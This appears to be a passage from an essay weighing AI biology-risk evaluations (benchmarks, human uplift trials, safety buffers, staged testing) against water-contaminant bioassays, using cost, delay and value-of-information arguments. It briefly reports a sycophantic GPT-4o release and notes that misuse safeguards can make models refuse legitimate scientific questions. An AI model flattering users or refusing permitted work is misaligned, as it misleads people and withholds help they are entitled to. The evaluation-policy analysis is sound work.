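The slow test gave better information but was worth less, because people remained exposed for four more years. When the regulator already knew more about the chemical's toxicity, the slow test was worth more despite the delay. Even then, the fast test provided far more value per dollar, which matters to an agency with thousands of untested chemicals and a fixed budget.

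For a regulator that weighs costs against benefits, the slow test could be worse than no test. In the most uncertain case, such a regulator would have cut exposure by 73% immediately, and waiting for the slow test raised the expected cost by about $2.3 billion. But this assumes the regulator does nothing until the result arrives. A provisional restriction, revised later, would avoid much of this loss.

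The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion about a real method. *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares a five-day animal study of gene activity with the traditional two-year rodent study, and finds the shorter one preferable in most scenarios. EPA developed the five-day method, so it has an interest in the result. Both studies use whole animals, so the comparison supports quick tests over slow ones but doesn't show whether targeted measurements are better than whole-system tests.

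### When a whole-system test adds most

A whole-system test is most useful when targeted tests can no longer rule out danger. When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out a serious risk. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and companies can't use a high score to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, because both would achieve it.

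A whole-system test is also more useful when an effect depends on how several parts interact. Each of the changes behind the sycophantic version of GPT-4o looked beneficial on its own, so more tests of the separate changes would not have revealed the problem.

If testers don't know what might cause a harm, they can't add it to a list of things to measure. Neale, Escher and colleagues note in *Effect-based monitoring to integrate the mixture hazards of chemicals* that drinking-water rules cover about 100 to 200 chemicals, while open-ended chemical screening regularly detects thousands of signals. They call adding ever more chemicals to the lists futile. This slightly overstates the case, because measuring 6PPD-quinone became very useful once researchers had traced the salmon deaths to it.

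Finally, a test before release is worth more if the release can't be reversed. Suppose the company in the example could notice a mistake and tighten its safeguards within a few months, so that releasing a dangerous model did only $20 million of harm. Even after a positive result, the expected harm would be under $9 million, so the company would release the model without the $15 million safeguards. The trial would then be worth nothing before release, although it might still help the company decide when to add safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't correct a mistake this way.

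### What the tests cost

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, compares its $1.9 million cost with the costs of two biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, cost $0.4 million. LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. He concludes that a shortage of people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

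A company can run an existing benchmark on each new model at little cost, whereas a trial covers only the models its participants used. But Righetti argues that much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models did not beat experts, and that most benchmarks lose this use within months. This is a good reason not to rely on old benchmarks for reassurance, though they can still show that a new model is unexpectedly weak.

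His cost comparison also somewhat understates what an adequate trial would cost, because this one had less than a fifth of the participants it needed. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the price would not rise fivefold, but each extra person would still need laboratory space and supplies for eight weeks. He adds that including another model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if they can switch between models, as they could in this trial, but measuring each model's effect separately would require a separate group for each.

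Time is a more serious obstacle. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Hong and colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025, and four new frontier models appeared during that time. They published the trial in February 2026.

Tests of water are much cheaper and quicker. SCCWRP's *Detecting chemical contaminants via cell bioassays* gives typical figures for 2026:

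| | Cell bioassay | Traditional toxicity test on whole organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per test | Hundreds of dollars, up to about $1,000 | $1,000 or more |
| Time to a result | Hours to two days | Days to weeks |
| Samples a mid-sized laboratory can test in one run | About 50 to 100 | About 15 |

According to Neale and colleagues, cell bioassays take three to four days or more, including sample preparation. That is too slow for minute-by-minute control of a treatment plant, but usually fast enough to monitor chemical pollution, because it rarely reaches immediately poisonous levels in a public water supply. They suggest testing treated water every three or six months.

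### Periodic trials as a check on benchmarks

Righetti proposes something similar for AI. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every model. Researchers would run an in-depth trial perhaps twice a year, and more often over time, to check whether the benchmarks still indicate what people can do. Companies could pool the funding, or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. If decisions required constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

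Neale and colleagues suggest the same division of labour for water. A utility could establish how its bioassay results relate to something easy to measure, such as the water's cloudiness, and then use that measurement for daily control.

This works only if benchmark scores predict trial results. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. If biology benchmarks predict as poorly, periodic trials would reveal the problem, but companies would have no sound basis for judging models released between trials. Two trials a year would also take a long time to establish a relationship between scores and results, unless each trial compared several models in separate groups. And if new models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores can't show how much they have improved on the last model tested in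 a trial.

Righetti says his proposal fails when a release can't be rolled back, when the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or when the next trial is too far away. If a company controls access to its model and misuse is unlikely, a few months of extra risk may be tolerable, because the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result.

A safety buffer can cover part of the gap between trials. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set their alarm below the dangerous level. For example, if beginners' success rate with AI rises by 2 percentage points a month and the next result is eight months away, the alarm should be at least 16 points below that level. But developers can learn how quickly the success rate is rising only from earlier trials. The laboratory trial provided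 a first measurement, but the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests this measurement is already out of date.

### Bioassays first or benchmarks first?

Water laboratories can begin with the broad test. *SIMONI (Smart Integrated Monitoring) as a novel bioanalytical strategy* (van der Oost, Sileno and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch method in which laboratories test extracts from absorbent samplers in 14 bioassays and run another test with live water fleas at the site. At this stage, chemists measure only a few inorganic substances, such as metals and ammonium. They do more expensive analysis only for sites where the bioassays indicate a risk.

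In 45 field campaigns, mostly near Amsterdam, the method indicated higher risks among greenhouses and in undiluted sewage effluent. It ranked the sites much as a calculation from chemical measurements did. The researchers had already classed the greenhouse and effluent sites as heavily polluted, so the results show that the method can find obvious problems cheaply, but they are weaker evidence that it would find hidden ones. Denslow, Schlenk and colleagues propose the same order for California, with open-ended chemical screening as the follow-up so that chemists can identify a cause that isn't on the usual lists.

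Screening saves money only if most sites pass. Let s be the cost of screening one site, c the cost of the full chemical analysis, and f the share of sites that the screen flags. Screening first costs s + f × c per site, which is less than c if

f < 1 − s/c

If four bioassays cost $500 each and chemical analysis costs an invented $10,000, screening with the bioassays first saves money when it flags fewer than 80% of sites for chemical analysis. The screen must also be sensitive enough. *Effect Based Monitoring in Water Safety Planning* (Neale, Leusch and Escher, 2020) recommends three or four assays for most purposes, chosen to suit the type of water. One human-cell assay responds to estradiol at about a fiftieth of the concentration required for a common yeast assay. The yeast assay is adequate for treated sewage, but it would often miss low levels of estrogen in drinking water.

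AI evaluators usually begin with benchmarks. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) defend this practice by appealing to the European legal principle that a regulator's demands must be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. They suggest starting with cheap tests on which a failure would be informative, then moving to more realistic tests if the results are inconclusive, worrying or close to the maximum score.

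Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that might help criminals find unknown flaws in software. In HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, evaluators show the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software, but success is only a weak sign of danger. Evaluators could then move to BountyBench, which has more realistic tasks, or to CyberGym, which has more tasks and appears to be the most expensive. Mougan and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good way to measure how much information each test provides, so regulators still have to use judgement.

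The testing orders for water and AI both put a cheap test first, but they rely on different results to reach a conclusion. A bioassay is cheap and covers many chemicals at once, while chemical analysis can't rule out substances that aren't on its list. In AI, a benchmark is cheap compared with a trial with people, and a clear failure on an easy benchmark can rule out an ability.

That reasoning applies to what a model can do, but much less to what it tends to do, because nobody can list every way it might misbehave. For misbehaviour, the order used for water makes more sense. An automated audit such as Petri can first search widely at low cost, and evaluators can then design targeted tests for whatever it finds. Benchmarks also stop being useful for screening abilities once every model passes them, because every model then needs the expensive test.

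### The case against more tests

The decision rule already counts delay and false alarms, but people who call for more testing can easily overlook them. In the example, more than half of the positive results are false, and each false alarm costs the company $15 million. Users are affected too, since safeguards against biological misuse can also make a model refuse legitimate scientific questions. Bioassays can also give false alarms. Neale, Leusch and Escher warn that dying cells can produce a misleading signal or hide a real one, so laboratories have to check separately whether the cells survived.

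A correct result may also be useless if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Neale and colleagues say that water managers need guidance on what to do after a bioassay result exceeds its trigger value. California has required bioassays for some recycled water since 2020, but in March 2026 SCCWRP said the data were still helping the state decide whether to develop health-based thresholds for follow-up.

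Righetti advises AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. He also advises them to think in advance about what result would require safeguards. Parry and colleagues provide a possible starting point. Their forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial would be associated with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

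But the better prepared a company is, the less it may need the trial. If the safeguards in the example cost $3 million instead of $15 million, the company should use them even after a negative result, so the trial could not change its decision. This is a strong argument for buying cheap safeguards before expensive tests. It doesn't apply if the safeguards are costly or unreliable, or if the company is considering removing them.

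The last objection is that a test can be dangerous. The Google DeepMind paper points out that nobody can test directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, so evaluators have to use substitutes, such as questions about making a pathogen. The laboratory trial came closer to a direct test by having beginners produce a harmless virus. Righetti wants future studies to examine whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapon designs, and acknowledges that these studies would need more careful oversight. Such a study could produce the designs it was meant to assess, and a detailed report of where the models failed could help someone else avoid the same mistakes. For the most dangerous tasks, evaluators should probably keep using safer substitutes, even though the results will leave more doubt about the real risk.
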